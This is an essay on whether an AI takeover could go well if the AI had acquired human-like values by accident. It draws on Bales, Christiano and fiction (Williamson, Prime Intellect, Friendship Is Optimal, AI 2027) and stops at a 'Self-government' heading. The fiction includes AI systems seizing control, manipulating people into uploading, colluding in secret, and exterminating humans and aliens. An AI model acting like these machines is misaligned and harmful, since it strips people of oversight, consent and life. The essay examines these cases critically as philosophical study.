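# Whether an AI takeover could go well if the AI had acquired human-like values by accident

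## The scenario, the question and the terms

An AI takeover is a hypothetical event in which one or more AI systems gain lasting control over the future and humans can no longer overrule them. Most writers on AI safety treat it as a catastrophe because they expect the AI to want something that nobody else has reason to value. Their stock example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine that turns all the matter it can reach into paperclips. An AI gets its aims from training, which instils them imprecisely. The result could be an AI that wants paperclips, but it could also be one that wants some of what people want, such as company, music, knowledge, or a world with people in it.

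Suppose a company trains a very capable system as a general assistant, and some years later that system and its copies run the power grids, the factories and the armies, and answer to no one. Along the way the system has acquired a liking for stories and puzzles, a sense of fairness that it applies only in some cases, and a wish for humans to exist. "Accidental" here means only that nobody chose these aims. Nobody outside the system can now remove them. Whether the future it builds would be good depends partly on which human values it acquired and whom it applies them to, and partly on what we compare that future with.

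### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales uses "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems actively seize power and thereby disempower humanity. His definition excludes a group of humans using AI to seize power for themselves, and a slow drift into a world too complicated for people to steer.

Bales then distinguishes two meanings of "power". "Power to" is the capacity to do a broad range of things, and money, factories and technology all add to it. "Power over" is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't. When one party has illegitimate power over another, someone necessarily loses. But one party can gain "power to" while others also benefit. A researcher who cures cancer, for example, gets rich while other people get healthier. The usual argument that AI systems will seek power concerns "power to", because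 it helps with almost any goal. So AI systems gaining this kind of power doesn't by itself mean that humans lose out. That requires a further step, such as the AI taking resources people need or using its new capacities to control them.

Bales describes three ways humans could lose. Domination is illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, with food, shelter, friends and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement means that humanity as a species no longer has a say in the decisions that shape civilisation, either through a democratic vote or through the whims of a single human dictator.

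Bales assumes for most of his argument that the AI has no concern for human flourishing. The present question drops that assumption, and without it a takeover might not bring incapacitation, domination and disenfranchisement all together. An AI that was fond of people might enrich their daily lives, so incapacitation need not follow. Whether it would dominate them is disputed. On one view that Bales discusses, power over people is not domination if its holder uses it for their benefit, as an honourable basketball coach does with a team. On another, which he draws from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, the ability to control people is enough, however kindly the holder behaves. Disenfranchisement would remain whatever the AI's values, because an AI in permanent control might consult people but could stop whenever it chose. Anyone who thinks that a takeover could go well therefore has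 to think that a future can be good even though humanity has no secure say in it.

Whether an AI has reason to take over also depends on the scope of its goals. Bales contrasts a trading system that gives advice on one stock trade within the next minute with a system that aims to make as much money as possible, without limit of time or means. Only goals of the second sort, which he calls broadly scoped, give an AI much reason to take charge of a civilisation. An AI with the human-like aim of bringing as much poetry as possible into existence might have such a reason, unlike one that just enjoys writing a good sonnet when asked. Bales considers the arguments for expecting AI to have broadly scoped goals speculative, and he guesses that AI won't insatiably seek power. The question here assumes a takeover, which one can accept for the sake of argument without thinking it likely.

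### Trying to do what people want, and happening to do it

Much of the disagreement over whether a takeover could go well depends on what "aligned" means. Many researchers use the definition from Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), which is that an AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano meant this to describe the AI's motives, so an aligned AI can still misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral mistake, just as a devoted human assistant can.

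Christiano illustrated the point with a distinction from the philosophy of language. Suppose an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer actually prefers oranges. On the *de dicto* reading (roughly, "according to the words"), the assistant is trying to do what the employer wants, because that is how it understands its goal. On the *de re* reading ("according to the thing"), it isn't, because it is trying to buy apples and the employer doesn't want apples. Christiano calls this assistant aligned. He grants that one could defend the *de re* reading, but he likes it less because it brings in many problems that he considers less urgent and that probably need quite different techniques.

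Accidental values reverse Christiano's example. The assistant now loves oranges itself and doesn't care what its employer wants. It fills the kitchen with oranges, and the employer is delighted. This assistant is aligned de re but not de dicto. As long as the employer's tastes stay the same, nobody could tell from its purchases that it isn't devoted to the employer. If the employer stops liking oranges, a devoted assistant will find out and change the order, and a good one, as Christiano notes, will consider whether the matter is important enough to ask about. The assistant that loves oranges has no reason to ask and will keep buying them. If an AI had permanent control, humanity would be in the employer's position, and humanity has changed its mind about many things, including slavery.

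Christiano also warns against inferring a system's motives from its training objective. Natural selection optimised humans for reproductive fitness, yet people don't try to maximise their number of descendants. An AI could likewise acquire values by accident, whether good or bad.

Rob Bensinger would define "misaligned" differently. He edited Nate Soares's essay *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future, but far from sufficient*, which sorts possible futures by how much of their potential value they realise. When a reader asked in the discussion of the essay whether misaligned AI wasn't bad by definition, Bensinger replied with an example. An alien cares only about having as much computing matter in the universe as possible, and it builds an AI that fills the universe with computing matter because the AI happens to value calculating pi. Bensinger would say that this AI is aligned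 with the alien by default, or by accident, rather than that it is misaligned and happens to do what the alien wants. He would likewise use the term "aligned-by-default AI" for the prediction that AI will do exactly what humans want even though humans make no effort to steer it there.

Under Christiano's definition, by contrast, the pi-calculator is not aligned with the alien, because it isn't trying to do what the alien wants. This holds however well the result suits the alien.

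Two people can agree about what every AI would do and still disagree about whether a "misaligned AI" could produce an ideal future, because they use the label differently. In a made-up example, the makers of a hundred superintelligent AIs did nothing to steer their values, and none of the AIs is trying to do what people want. Ten happen to do exactly what people would want, twenty build futures about half as good, and seventy fill space with junk. On Christiano's usage, all hundred are misaligned, so one misaligned AI in ten produces an ideal future. On Bensinger's, the first ten don't count as misaligned, so no misaligned AI produces one. Bensinger exempts only an AI that does more or less exactly what we want, so the middle twenty are misaligned on both usages, and an AI with partly human values most resembles those twenty.

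"By default" is also ambiguous. Wentworth (2020), in *Alignment By Default*, had earlier asked whether AI would turn out aligned if development carried on as it was, with more data, more computing power and researchers trying whatever seemed to work. He put the chance at about 10%. His default includes a great deal of human work, though none of it follows a special plan for alignment, whereas Bensinger's includes no steering at all.

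The choice of words also affects people's intuitions. The essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* suggests that many people expect little value from unaligned AI because the phrase makes them think of the paperclip maximiser, or at least of a mind with alien or random preferences. Its evidence, a Twitter poll, is weak, but the worry is reasonable. Christiano's usage seems better for this question. If "aligned" describes what an AI is trying to do, then an AI with accidental values is unaligned even if it produces good outcomes, and whether it would produce them remains an open question.

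### Values like ours and values about us

"Human values" can also mean either values that resemble ours in content or values that concern human beings. An AI could have the first kind, which this report calls human-like values, without the second. Suppose an AI loves art. It composes requiems that would make a person weep, and it understands why, but it doesn't care whether any people exist. It takes cities apart for materials to build concert halls in which only it will ever listen. Its love of art doesn't protect anyone from it. Bales cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that an AI with no feelings about you either way may still have a use for your atoms, which applies to an AI that makes art as much as to one that makes paperclips.

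An AI could keep people as ornaments, as a landowner keeps carp in a pond. It might feed them well, breed them for their looks, arrange them on terraces and be upset to lose one. Its values would be human-regarding, since they concern human beings, but hardly anyone would want to live under them or recognise them as their own.

An AI could have both sorts, for instance a capacity for friendship that includes human friends. It could also have neither, like the paperclip maximiser. Evidence of one sort is poor evidence of the other. For example, an AI's real curiosity or sense of beauty would tell us little about how it would treat us. Human-like values also need not be kind, since spite and the love of dominating others are human too.

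These two imaginary machines also show why it matters whether someone hopes to preserve humanity or the AI's values. Someone might wish to leave those values as they are because they seem good enough, or to see them corrected before lock-in, the point after which the values that steer the future can no longer change. The art-lover's values could last forever in a universe without humans, and people could survive under an AI that later revises its aims beyond recognition. So an argument for keeping the AI's values does not show that people will survive, and an AI's resolve to keep people alive is no reason to want its values kept. Survival also comes in degrees. The people on the terraces are alive and well fed, but they have lost most of what Bales means by the capacity to construct a flourishing life.

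### Compared with what

Whether a future counts as good often depends on what would have happened otherwise. Writers on this subject compare it with one of three alternatives, and they don't always say which.

The lowest standard of comparison is usually an extinction in which a war or a plague kills everyone, no AI carries on, and nothing from Earth remains in the universe. Compared with this, even a takeover by the art-lover may look like a gain. A takeover could still be worse than extinction, since an empty universe contains no suffering.

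An aligned AI is a much higher bar. It tries to do what people want, including what they would want on reflection. Soares's essay uses the name "Strong Utopia" only for futures that realise at least 95% of the potential value. By that measure, a takeover that realised half would be an enormous loss, although the people living in it might have few complaints.

A takeover can also be compared with rule by people, meaning what actual humans would do with the future if they kept control of it. This standard varies a good deal depending on who is in control. Bales points out that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. The comparison also differs from the one with an aligned AI, because actual people may never reflect in the way that the definition of an aligned AI assumes.

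Whether a takeover counts as going well depends on what it is compared with. Suppose extinction scores 0, a particular human government 40 and an aligned AI 100. A takeover that scores 30 is then far better than extinction, somewhat worse than the government and far worse than the aligned AI. The right comparison depends on the available choices. A laboratory that could wait and build an aligned AI should compare the takeover with that. If the only alternative is a war that nobody would survive, the takeover should be compared with extinction. Christiano calls an unaligned AI a "good successor" if it would be reasonable to hand it the future, and he tests for this by comparing the handover with a gamble between extinction and an aligned AI. The verdict also depends on whether the AI systems already exist. Bales notes that if AI systems had moral status and outnumbered us, it might be just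 for them to hold most of the influence once they existed, but it wouldn't follow that anyone should have created them.

These comparisons all cover far more than Earth. An AI with broadly scoped goals and enough time has no reason to stop at one planet, so people discussing takeover measure the stakes by the reachable universe, the part of space that ships from Earth could still reach despite the universe's expansion. Bales describes a case in which humanity keeps most of Earth's resources and builds a flourishing society there, while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation in it. The AI systems might spare Earth because they care slightly about people, but they might equally do so because humans hold weapons powerful enough to deter an attack. A flourishing Earth therefore wouldn't show that the AI systems cared about the people on it.

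The Milky Way has at least a hundred billion stars, and in this case humans hold most of a single planet. Bales leaves open whether this counts as disempowerment. He thinks the answer depends partly on whether the AI systems build something morally desirable in their own sphere, and partly on whether morality is insatiable, in the sense that it calls for vast resources wherever they are available. If one flourishing planet already contains most of what matters, people could lose the rest of the galaxy without losing much. If each further planet like it would add as much value as the first, almost everything at stake depends on what the AI systems do with the other stars.

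## Fictional futures run by machines that care about people

Novelists have written whole books about machines similar to the AI that kept people like carp. These books are useful test cases because they describe in detail the machine's goal, what people gained and lost, and what happened to everything that wasn't human. In most of these stories, somebody chose the machine's goal on purpose, whereas in the takeover scenario nobody did. But in both cases, nobody chose what the machine would do with that goal once it had unlimited power.

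### Machines that protect people from harm

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947), an inventor named Sledge builds a race of robots, the humanoids, whose single Prime Directive is to serve and obey, and guard men from harm. They spread from planet to planet, take over all the work, and then take away whatever might hurt somebody, including tools, kitchen knives and steering wheels. They perform brain surgery on anyone who is unhappy about this, which leaves the person content. Sledge tries to destroy the humanoids' central machinery but fails, and they operate on him too. The hero, a salesman named Underhill, assures them that he is perfectly happy and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left for him to do.

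The humanoids' directive is to obey people as well as guard them, but guarding takes priority whenever an order carries a risk, and most things worth doing carry some. People still have food and shelter, but they lose the chance to do something worthwhile, which Bales thinks a flourishing life also needs.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in the 1990s and put online in 2002, a computer scientist called Lawrence builds his machines on Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a machine to harm a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second requires it to obey humans unless that means harming someone. The Third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the other two.

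The largest of these computers, Prime Intellect, works out how to move and rebuild matter at will, and Lawrence has a few minutes to add limits. He makes it a serious violation of the First Law to alter a human being without permission, or to read a human mind to understand or predict what the person will do. Prime Intellect accepts both rules. He then tries to forbid it to use technology on anyone's surroundings without permission. It rejects this rule because it is already restarting the heart of a 106-year-old woman called Caroline, which the First Law compels and the new rule would prohibit. A nurse in a nearby hospital has given her a fatal dose of morphine.

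Williams makes clear how little the machine understands while it does this. It saves Caroline's life by removing the morphine from her brain, without yet knowing about the cancer pain this brings back. It removes her tumours, and it learns from a medical encyclopaedia that she is simply old and that the same thing will happen to everyone. It also replaces the radioactive atoms in the world's nuclear weapons because it sees no good reason for the weapons to exist. Later, in what the characters call the Change, it moves humanity into a simulated world where nobody stays dead.

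Nearly six hundred years later, people can have almost anything they ask for. Some have turned themselves into animals or given up their bodies. Thrill-seekers known as Death Jockeys sign contracts to die painfully, and Prime Intellect brings them back. Others have found a gap in Lawrence's rule about minds. The rule forbids Prime Intellect to work out for itself which neurons produce pleasure, but a person can order it to stimulate neurons one at a time and then tell it which ones felt good. People who find the right neurons do nothing but have them stimulated.

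On the novel's website, Williams describes this as the best possible future, with no war, no sickness and no fear, "and nothing to do". Underhill had the same complaint, but Prime Intellect forbids people very little, and they are idle because nothing they do is needed.

The aliens fare much worse. Lawrence had defined "human" to exclude animals and aliens, and about four hundred other planets had alien life. Prime Intellect reasoned that there was a very small risk the aliens would someday do to humanity what it could do to them, but that the harm would be very great, so it made their worlds "inactive". Lawrence insists that the aliens aren't gone, then admits that they have little chance of ever running again. Caroline calls it murder. The aliens far outnumbered the humans alive at the time.

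Prime Intellect also keeps reassessing what it has done. For each possible act it calculates an "action potential", which is the harm acting would cause divided by the harm not acting would cause. If the number falls below one, it has to act. The number for reversing the Change was once 37. It fell to about 12 when a woman called AnneMarie lost her mind, and it is 4.6 when Caroline comes to confront Lawrence. By the machine's estimate, reversing the Change would still do more than four times as much harm as leaving it alone.

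Caroline disputes the number. She tells the machine that people who do nothing except stimulate their own brains are no longer human, so the Change has in effect killed them, and that given eternity everyone will end up the same way. The figure drops to 1.12. If the numerator is held fixed, her argument has made the harm of carrying on look about four times as great. Lawrence says he agrees with her, then asks the machine to start looking for his own pleasure neurons. The number falls to 0.999. Prime Intellect now has to reverse the Change, which it lacks the resources to do, and it breaks down along with the world it was running. The Laws have not changed, but the machine has become less sure who is human.

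### Machines that give people what they want

A machine that tried to satisfy people's values might seem safer, since anybody who valued having something to do would get it. *Friendship Is Optimal* (2012), a My Little Pony fan fiction by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is about such a machine. According to TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling, the toy company Hasbro commissions an official online game set in the ponies' homeland, Equestria. The studio's head, an AI expert named Hanna, builds an AI version of the ponies' ruler, Princess Celestia, and gives it one basic drive, to satisfy everybody's values "through friendship and ponies". Readers call the AI CelestAI.

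CelestAI concludes that it can satisfy people best by running their minds as software. When people "emigrate to Equestria", a machine scans their brains and they wake as ponies, each in a world fitted to them. They get adventure, work if they like it, and friends, many of whom CelestAI has created for them. They also lose their human bodies and, eventually, the Earth.

Unlike the humanoids, CelestAI needs a person's consent before it uploads them. But according to TV Tropes, it knows human psychology so well, and has so much influence over events, that it could get almost anyone to agree, however reluctant they were at first. The site's example is Lars, a character whom CelestAI manipulates. Those who hold out watch civilisation collapse as everyone around them leaves. CelestAI also needs ever more matter to run Equestria, so it takes other planets apart, including planets with intelligent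 life. As with Prime Intellect, its goal concerns humans but doesn't protect anyone outside the machine's definition of a human.

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's short story "Failed Utopia #4-2" (2009), the maker of an AI has given it almost the right goal. The AI makes Mars and Venus habitable, then sends men to Mars and women to Venus because it has worked out that both can be happier with partners designed for them than with each other. A married man wakes up on Mars beside a woman made to suit him, while his wife is on Venus with a man made to suit her. He is frightened because he will probably come to love the new woman.

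He has health, safety, company and the prospect of love. If someone had asked him beforehand what he valued, he might have listed much the same things and not thought to add that he wanted to love the particular woman he had married. Other people lose much the same thing, since half of everyone's friends and relations are now on another planet.

### Creatures bred to approve

In AI 2027, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, training gives an AI values that its makers don't want. This AI is closer to one with accidental values than the AIs in the older stories are. In one of the scenario's two endings, the companies keep racing each other and humanity dies.

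The AI, Agent-4, belongs to a fictional company named OpenBrain and begins as a copy of an assistant the company had trained to be helpful, harmless and honest. Further training rewards it for succeeding at long technical tasks, which gradually distorts its original character. By the end, its strongest drives include writing code that works and budgeting its computing power well. It also has curiosity and a desire for knowledge and power. Curiosity is a very human-like value, but it does people no good in this scenario.

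Agent-4 is also like a person in that it has many conflicting impulses and can't easily tell which are its real goals. It puts off the question and builds a successor, Agent-5, with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4 to grow and flourish however it likes. Agent-5 makes a secret deal with its Chinese rival, and together they design a joint replacement, Consensus-1, which inherits the values of both.

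For a while, most diseases have cures, poverty has ended, and people who have lost their jobs receive a luxurious basic income. But the factories need the land, so in mid-2030 the AI Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons, lets them spread quietly, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival".

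A few years later, data centres, laboratories and particle colliders cover the Earth. Bioengineered creatures live among them, resembling humans about as much as corgis resemble wolves. They sit all day in an office-like setting, looking at readouts of events and excitedly approving of them, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. Animals and plants survive as genomes in a memory bank, with brain scans where appropriate.

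The office setting seems deliberate. Agent-4's training rewarded it for pleasing its overseers, and a taste for approval could outlast any interest in the people who gave it. Creatures bred for the job supply that approval more reliably than people would. Hardly anyone would accept this outcome as human survival, although by a loose enough test Agent-4 has human-regarding values and something of humanity survives under it. The stored brain scans would help only if somebody ran them, and nobody in the scenario does.

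### An offer from happier aliens

All these machines impose their future on people or manoeuvre them into it. *Three Worlds Collide* (Yudkowsky, 2009) replaces the AI with aliens who say openly what they want to change. A human ship meets two other species at once. The Baby-Eaters eat most of their own young and consider this the heart of morality. In their fiction, according to Tropedia's *Three Worlds Collide* page, letting too many babies live marks a character as a monster. The Super Happy People are kind and far more powerful than the humans. They can't bear suffering and want to end it by altering the minds that suffer.

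The Super Happy People propose that all three species change. Humans would give up pain, embarrassment and heartbreak. The Baby-Eaters would eat their young only before the young become conscious. The Super Happy People would take on some human values, such as a sense of humour, and both they and the humans would adopt a harmless version of baby-eating. Every species concedes something, so it is hard to call the deal selfish. It is also hard to refuse, because the Super Happy People are strong enough to impose it.

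Yudkowsky published two endings on successive days in February 2009. In the "Normal Ending", humanity accepts the bargain. In the "True Ending", an officer called the Ship's Confessor, whose job is to stun anyone on board who goes mad, stuns the captain and takes command. He orders the ship back to the Huygens system, where the crew blow up the star. The explosion kills billions of people and cuts the only route by which the Super Happy People could reach the rest of humanity, so those people go on feeling pain.

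### How readers divide

Some readers admire CelestAI. In an online discussion of the story, one called it "a relatively good outcome as possibilities go" and said he could live with it, because he doubted that the most likely outcome of building a very powerful AI would be as good. Another joked that he would send everyone some of Equestria's money once they had all been uploaded. Contributors to TV Tropes, however, complain that some fans had to be told the story was cosmic horror, not wish-fulfilment.

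A science-fiction blogger who writes about an invented setting called the Eldraeverse called the humans in *Friendship is Optimal* "absurdly, backyard-moonshot lucky" in a 2016 post of the same title. Most of them continue as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves, and their values are satisfied, which is much more than he would expect from people who experiment with making gods. But he also found the implications "really horrifying", because CelestAI makes new thinking beings to satisfy the old ones and never checks whether the values it satisfies are sane or ethical. Someone whose deepest wish was to have grovelling servants could presumably have a palace full of them, each capable of caring about its own life.

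These two verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Readers who say they could live with CelestAI are comparing it with extinction or something like the paperclip maximiser. Those who are appalled are either comparing it with an AI that Hanna could have built with slightly more care, or considering what happens to the inhabitants of the other planets.

Lars's case is harder to settle. One commenter maintained that no true fact CelestAI could tell Lars would properly lead him to a new preference, so it might as well give him what he already wanted. Another answered that CelestAI does more than tell people facts, and also changes what they want through what it leaves out, how it tells a story and what it does to their circumstances. This commenter thought a good AI would sometimes let people feel dissatisfied, so that they would think about their preferences and perhaps revise them. I think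 the second commenter is more convincing, if only because a machine that can alter your values can satisfy them either by giving you what you want or by changing what you want, and changing it may be easier.

Some readers of "Failed Utopia #4-2" thought its world sounded like a great place to live. Another complained that the story treated women purely as objects of romance and sex, since neither the AI nor the hero thinks about female colleagues or board game rivals. Someone replied that this was the point, because the story is about one of the countless ways an AI could turn out almost right. If so, the complaint is a good criticism of the AI, which left most of what men and women are to each other out of its model.

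Yudkowsky wrote in his introduction to *Three Worlds Collide* that he meant it to illustrate some points about the nature of ethics, and that it was both widely popular and widely criticised. He regards the ending that kills billions as the good one. According to All The Tropes' *Three Worlds Collide/Analysis*, one of the most common reactions is surprise at this, from readers who thought the "Normal Ending" was better. Before the endings appeared, another reader went further than Yudkowsky and wanted to destroy the star at once. He saw no reason to care what the Baby-Eaters did to each other, since nobody wants to make lions eat vegetables.

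The two camps disagree even though they are comparing the same two futures. Those who prefer the bargain point to the billions of dead and ask what is so precious about embarrassment and heartbreak. Those who prefer the explosion think that people without any pain would no longer be quite human, and that a stronger party has no right to remake a weaker one for its own good. These comments come from a small number of enthusiasts, so we can't use them to estimate how common either opinion is, but they show that people can know exactly what an outcome contains and still disagree about whether it is good.

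### What a story can establish

Williamson describes a future in which nobody comes to harm, and most readers would not want to live in it. Anyone who thinks a future is good as long as nobody in it comes to harm must either give up that standard or accept Williamson's future as good. The argument works even if the humanoids are unlikely, since a general standard has to give the right answer in imaginary cases too. Prime Intellect's world is a similar problem for the idea that a good future is one where people get whatever they ask for. The creatures in the office are a problem for anyone who would be satisfied as long as beings like us survived and were pleased with how things were going.

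Equestria works less well as a refutation, because so many readers don't reject it. Philosophers who think a good life consists in getting what one wants may welcome it. For everyone else, it shows what else the standard needs, such as limits on manipulation and some regard for minds that aren't human.

A reader's disgust at a fictional future can mislead. Yudkowsky argued in *Eutopia is Scary* that even a successful future would shock people from our century if they arrived without time to adjust. He notes that people in the sixteenth century set cats on fire for entertainment, which no film-maker today would show even in a lowbrow comedy. Someone from that time might well find us peculiar. It helps to ask which part of a story causes the disgust. If CelestAI let everybody keep a human body, some of the revulsion would go away, and that part was probably only a reaction to having hooves.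 But the manipulation of Lars and the destruction of inhabited planets would be just as bad.

Novelists also arrange the world to suit the plot. Williams explains that to tell his story he had to assume a universe that permits what Prime Intellect does, so he treated the universe as a big computer. Novels also need conflict, and a book in which an AI took over and everyone was content would find few readers. Perhaps most importantly, human authors can describe only what humans can think of. A much more intelligent AI would have options that nobody has imagined, some of which might fit our ideas of "harm" or "consent" very badly.

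For these reasons, stories are poor evidence about what AI will be like. Extra detail makes a story more convincing but less probable. If a plot depends on five developments, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the whole plot has about a 17% chance. AI 2027 does make a claim about likelihood, since its racing ending is based on what seemed most plausible to the forecasters who wrote it. But they say that they aren't particularly attached to this version, that they explored many other branches, and that guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than the best humans is like predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The creatures in the office are one detail that depends on many such guesses.

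*Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), an essay on the fan-fiction site FIMFiction, argues that CelestAI is implausible. Iceman's story takes its picture of AI from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded. In that picture, an AI has a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and does whatever leads to the highest score. The essay objects that nothing anyone has built works like this. Its examples are the Go-playing program AlphaGo, the language model GPT, and AutoGPT, a program that has a language model work on a goal step by step. Nobody gives these systems an aim like "satisfy values through friendship and ponies" and then finds them pursuing it in ways nobody wanted.

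The essay also denies that any of these systems was an agent in the institute's sense. That claim is dated, now that companies sell AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Its point about goals has held up better, because developers still don't write an AI's values down as a formula. Hanna's particular mistake, a good goal with an odd phrase in it, is therefore an unlikely way for things to go wrong. Agent-4's tangle of drives is closer to how people now expect an AI's values to look. However, an AI like that might build another with a single goal, as Agent-4 does when it designs Agent-5, and then the older stories would become relevant again.

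Stories could affect what gets built, because language models learn from the web pages that contain and discuss them. AI 2027 suggests that this is why plots from science fiction keep turning up in the behaviour of real AI systems. A commenter once claimed, clearly as a joke, that CelestAI is more likely than a paperclip maximiser because the internet contains more discussion of ponies than of paperclips, though counting web pages can't predict what an AI will want.

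## Standards for judging such a future

Readers disagree about Equestria partly because they have different standards for a good future. CelestAI turns people into ponies and takes other planets apart to run Equestria. The result is a useful test case because it does very well by some standards and terribly by others.

Many of these standards start from well-being, in the philosophical sense of what is ultimately good for a person rather than merely useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from other kinds of value with the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good, but not good *for* the painting. Philosophers known as welfarists think that only well-being matters in the end, so we can judge a future entirely by how well the lives in it go. They still have to say what makes a life go well, and the main candidates are pleasure, getting what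 one wants, and a list of goods such as knowledge and friendship.

### Pleasure

For a hedonist, well-being is the balance of pleasure over pain. In Jeremy Bentham's simple version, a pleasure counts for more the longer and more intense it is, and nothing else about it matters. Critics test this by imagining a soul in heaven choosing between eighty years of a very fulfilling human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which feels only faint pleasure but can live as long as the soul likes. Suppose the human life contains 100 units of pleasure a year, or 8,000 in all, and the oyster's life a hundredth of a unit a year. After 800,000 years the oyster's total overtakes the human's, and Bentham would have to recommend being the oyster. Some people accept this, but many would choose the human life however long the oyster lived.

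An AI that had come to care only about pleasure might fill a galaxy with oyster-like creatures enjoying basic pleasures. John Stuart Mill tried to avoid this kind of result by adding quality to Bentham's measures of pleasure, duration and intensity, so that no amount of basic animal pleasure could equal the pleasure of reading Shakespeare. The standard objection is that if reading Shakespeare is better for some reason other than being more pleasant, Mill is no longer a hedonist.

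Robert Nozick's experience machine (1974) is a problem for the view that only experiences matter, however refined those experiences are. The machine would give you the experience of whatever you value most, such as writing a great novel or bringing about world peace. You wouldn't know you were in it, and it would never break down. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain way, not just feel as if we do and are.

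A hedonist's best reply is to explain the intuition away. People who pursue pleasure directly tend to miss it, since they can't lose themselves in a game while checking how much they are enjoying it. They get more pleasure if they believe the game is worth playing for its own sake. Our intuition against plugging in may be a similar belief, useful whether or not it is true. This shows only that the intuition could be mistaken. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the matter as unresolved and criticises philosophers who dismiss hedonism after only briefly discussing Nozick's example.

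Equestria does well by the standard of pleasure. According to the TV Tropes page on *Friendship is Optimal*, everyone who uploads has perfect health and feels only fairly minor pain, and a pony who "dies" goes to hospital. Some people still suffer mentally.

Equestria also differs from Nozick's machine in that people know they have uploaded. One character, David, has to learn magic from scratch, almost certainly because he values learning it that way. He lives in a "shard", a world that CelestAI has designed around him, but a friend's coffee shop sometimes connects to it. His magic works only inside a computer, but learning it is not obviously a lesser achievement than winning at chess, which also means nothing outside the game. His friendships are more doubtful, since CelestAI designs the inhabitants of each shard for the benefit of the human in it.

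### Satisfied desires

On a desire theory, your life goes well to the extent that you get what you want. This explains what is wrong with the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a great novel doesn't just want the experience of writing one. CelestAI's goal of satisfying people's values is close to a desire theory, but CelestAI can also change what people want.

Lars, who cares mostly about money and status, thinks that ponies are for girls. CelestAI can upload only people who consent, but the consent needn't be informed or even sober, and it seems to have put alcohol in his bloodstream to make him easier to persuade. His first month as a pony is miserable. He then learns that CelestAI could have altered his brain to make him enjoy it, and he asks why it didn't get him to want the alteration. It stares at him until he realises that it just has. CelestAI makes the change,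 and he spends most of his time drinking and having sex.

Desire theorists disagree about which desires count, and each version of the theory faces a difficult case. The view that only present desires count implies that an angry teenager who wants to shoot himself to punish his mother would be better off doing so. It also implies that Lars is doing very well after the alteration.

One way to judge a future is to add up the desires that people satisfy over their lifetimes. Derek Parfit objects with the example of a free, harmless drug that gives no pleasure. Once you are addicted, you wake up every morning with a very strong desire for it and suffer badly if you don't take it. Over forty years you would satisfy about 14,600 of these desires, yet you seem to have no reason to start taking the drug. An AI that counted satisfied desires could get everyone addicted to such a drug.

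A natural remedy is to give priority to desires about one's life as a whole, such as not wanting to be an addict, but people can form these desires without understanding the alternatives. An orphan who grew up in a monastery might stay a monk when offered work outside as a cook or a gardener because he has no idea what those lives are like. Anyone born after an AI takeover might be in his position, knowing only the ways of life that the AI had chosen to show them.

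A theory based on what a person would want if he knew all the relevant facts handles the orphan's case better, but it doesn't settle Lars's. With all the facts, the old Lars would presumably have refused to become a pony who enjoys being one, while the new Lars knows what happened to him and likes his life. Anyone who appeals to informed desires has to decide which Lars's desires count. John Rawls imagined a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on the university's lawns. Some philosophers accept that this life would be best for her. I suspect fewer would if an AI had given her that desire, which suggests that the origin of a desire matters as well as how much the person knows.

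Another awkward feature of desire theories is that, strictly, giving you something you don't want doesn't benefit you, even if you would want it if you were better informed. An AI trying to benefit you might therefore need to create the desire first.

A good test of an AI's influence on what people want is whether they could understand what it was doing, refuse it, and later undo it. Lars was drunk when he agreed to upload, and CelestAI had arranged for him to ask for the later change to his brain. Anyone who adopts this test, however, cares about whether people are in charge of their own minds as well as whether they get what they want. Counting only the desires people had before the AI began to influence them would be a worse test, because nobody could gain from changing their mind, and a child born later would have no desires that counted. Parents, teachers and advertisers also shape what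 people want, and we don't usually disregard all the results.

### A list of goods

Many philosophers think that some things are good for people for reasons other than being pleasant or wanted. Knowledge and friendship are the usual examples, and some add autonomy, meaning living one's own life in an informed and reflective way. Perfectionists choose these goods by asking what develops human nature. Others rely on considered judgement, which hedonists and desire theorists ultimately have to do as well.

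Critics commonly call such lists elitist, because an item can count as good for people who neither want it nor enjoy it. If an AI that had acquired a love of learning and company made everyone attend seminars and dinner parties forever, then on a strict list theory even the people who attended unwillingly may be doing rather well. Some philosophers therefore count a good only if the person also wants or enjoys it. But the AI could satisfy that condition by altering people until they liked the dinners, as happened to Lars. It seems safer to keep autonomy on the list and to separate what is good for people from what anybody may do to them, so that someone can think seminars would benefit everyone and still oppose forcing people to attend.

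Equestria offers companionship and a great deal to learn. But its inhabitants will probably never find out that CelestAI is destroying whole civilisations to get material for their world, and they lack autonomy whenever CelestAI prefers them to decide differently.

At present, it seldom matters which of the three theories a charity or a government believes, because money, education and health help people on all of them, as the philosopher William MacAskill explains in *Better Futures* (2025). In an essay he wrote with Fin Moorhouse for the series, he argues that the theories' implications diverge once a civilisation can design new kinds of beings. It could fill space with "happiness machines", which feel bliss but have no meaningful autonomy or growth. On a list theory, that future loses almost everything of value. The civilisation could instead produce rich lives full of effort, understanding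 and friendship, but if only experience matters, this would waste vast resources that could have run happiness machines. An AI that had absorbed one of these theories by accident and applied it to a galaxy might therefore build a future that looks nearly ideal to people who share the theory but nearly worthless to those who don't.

### Self-government

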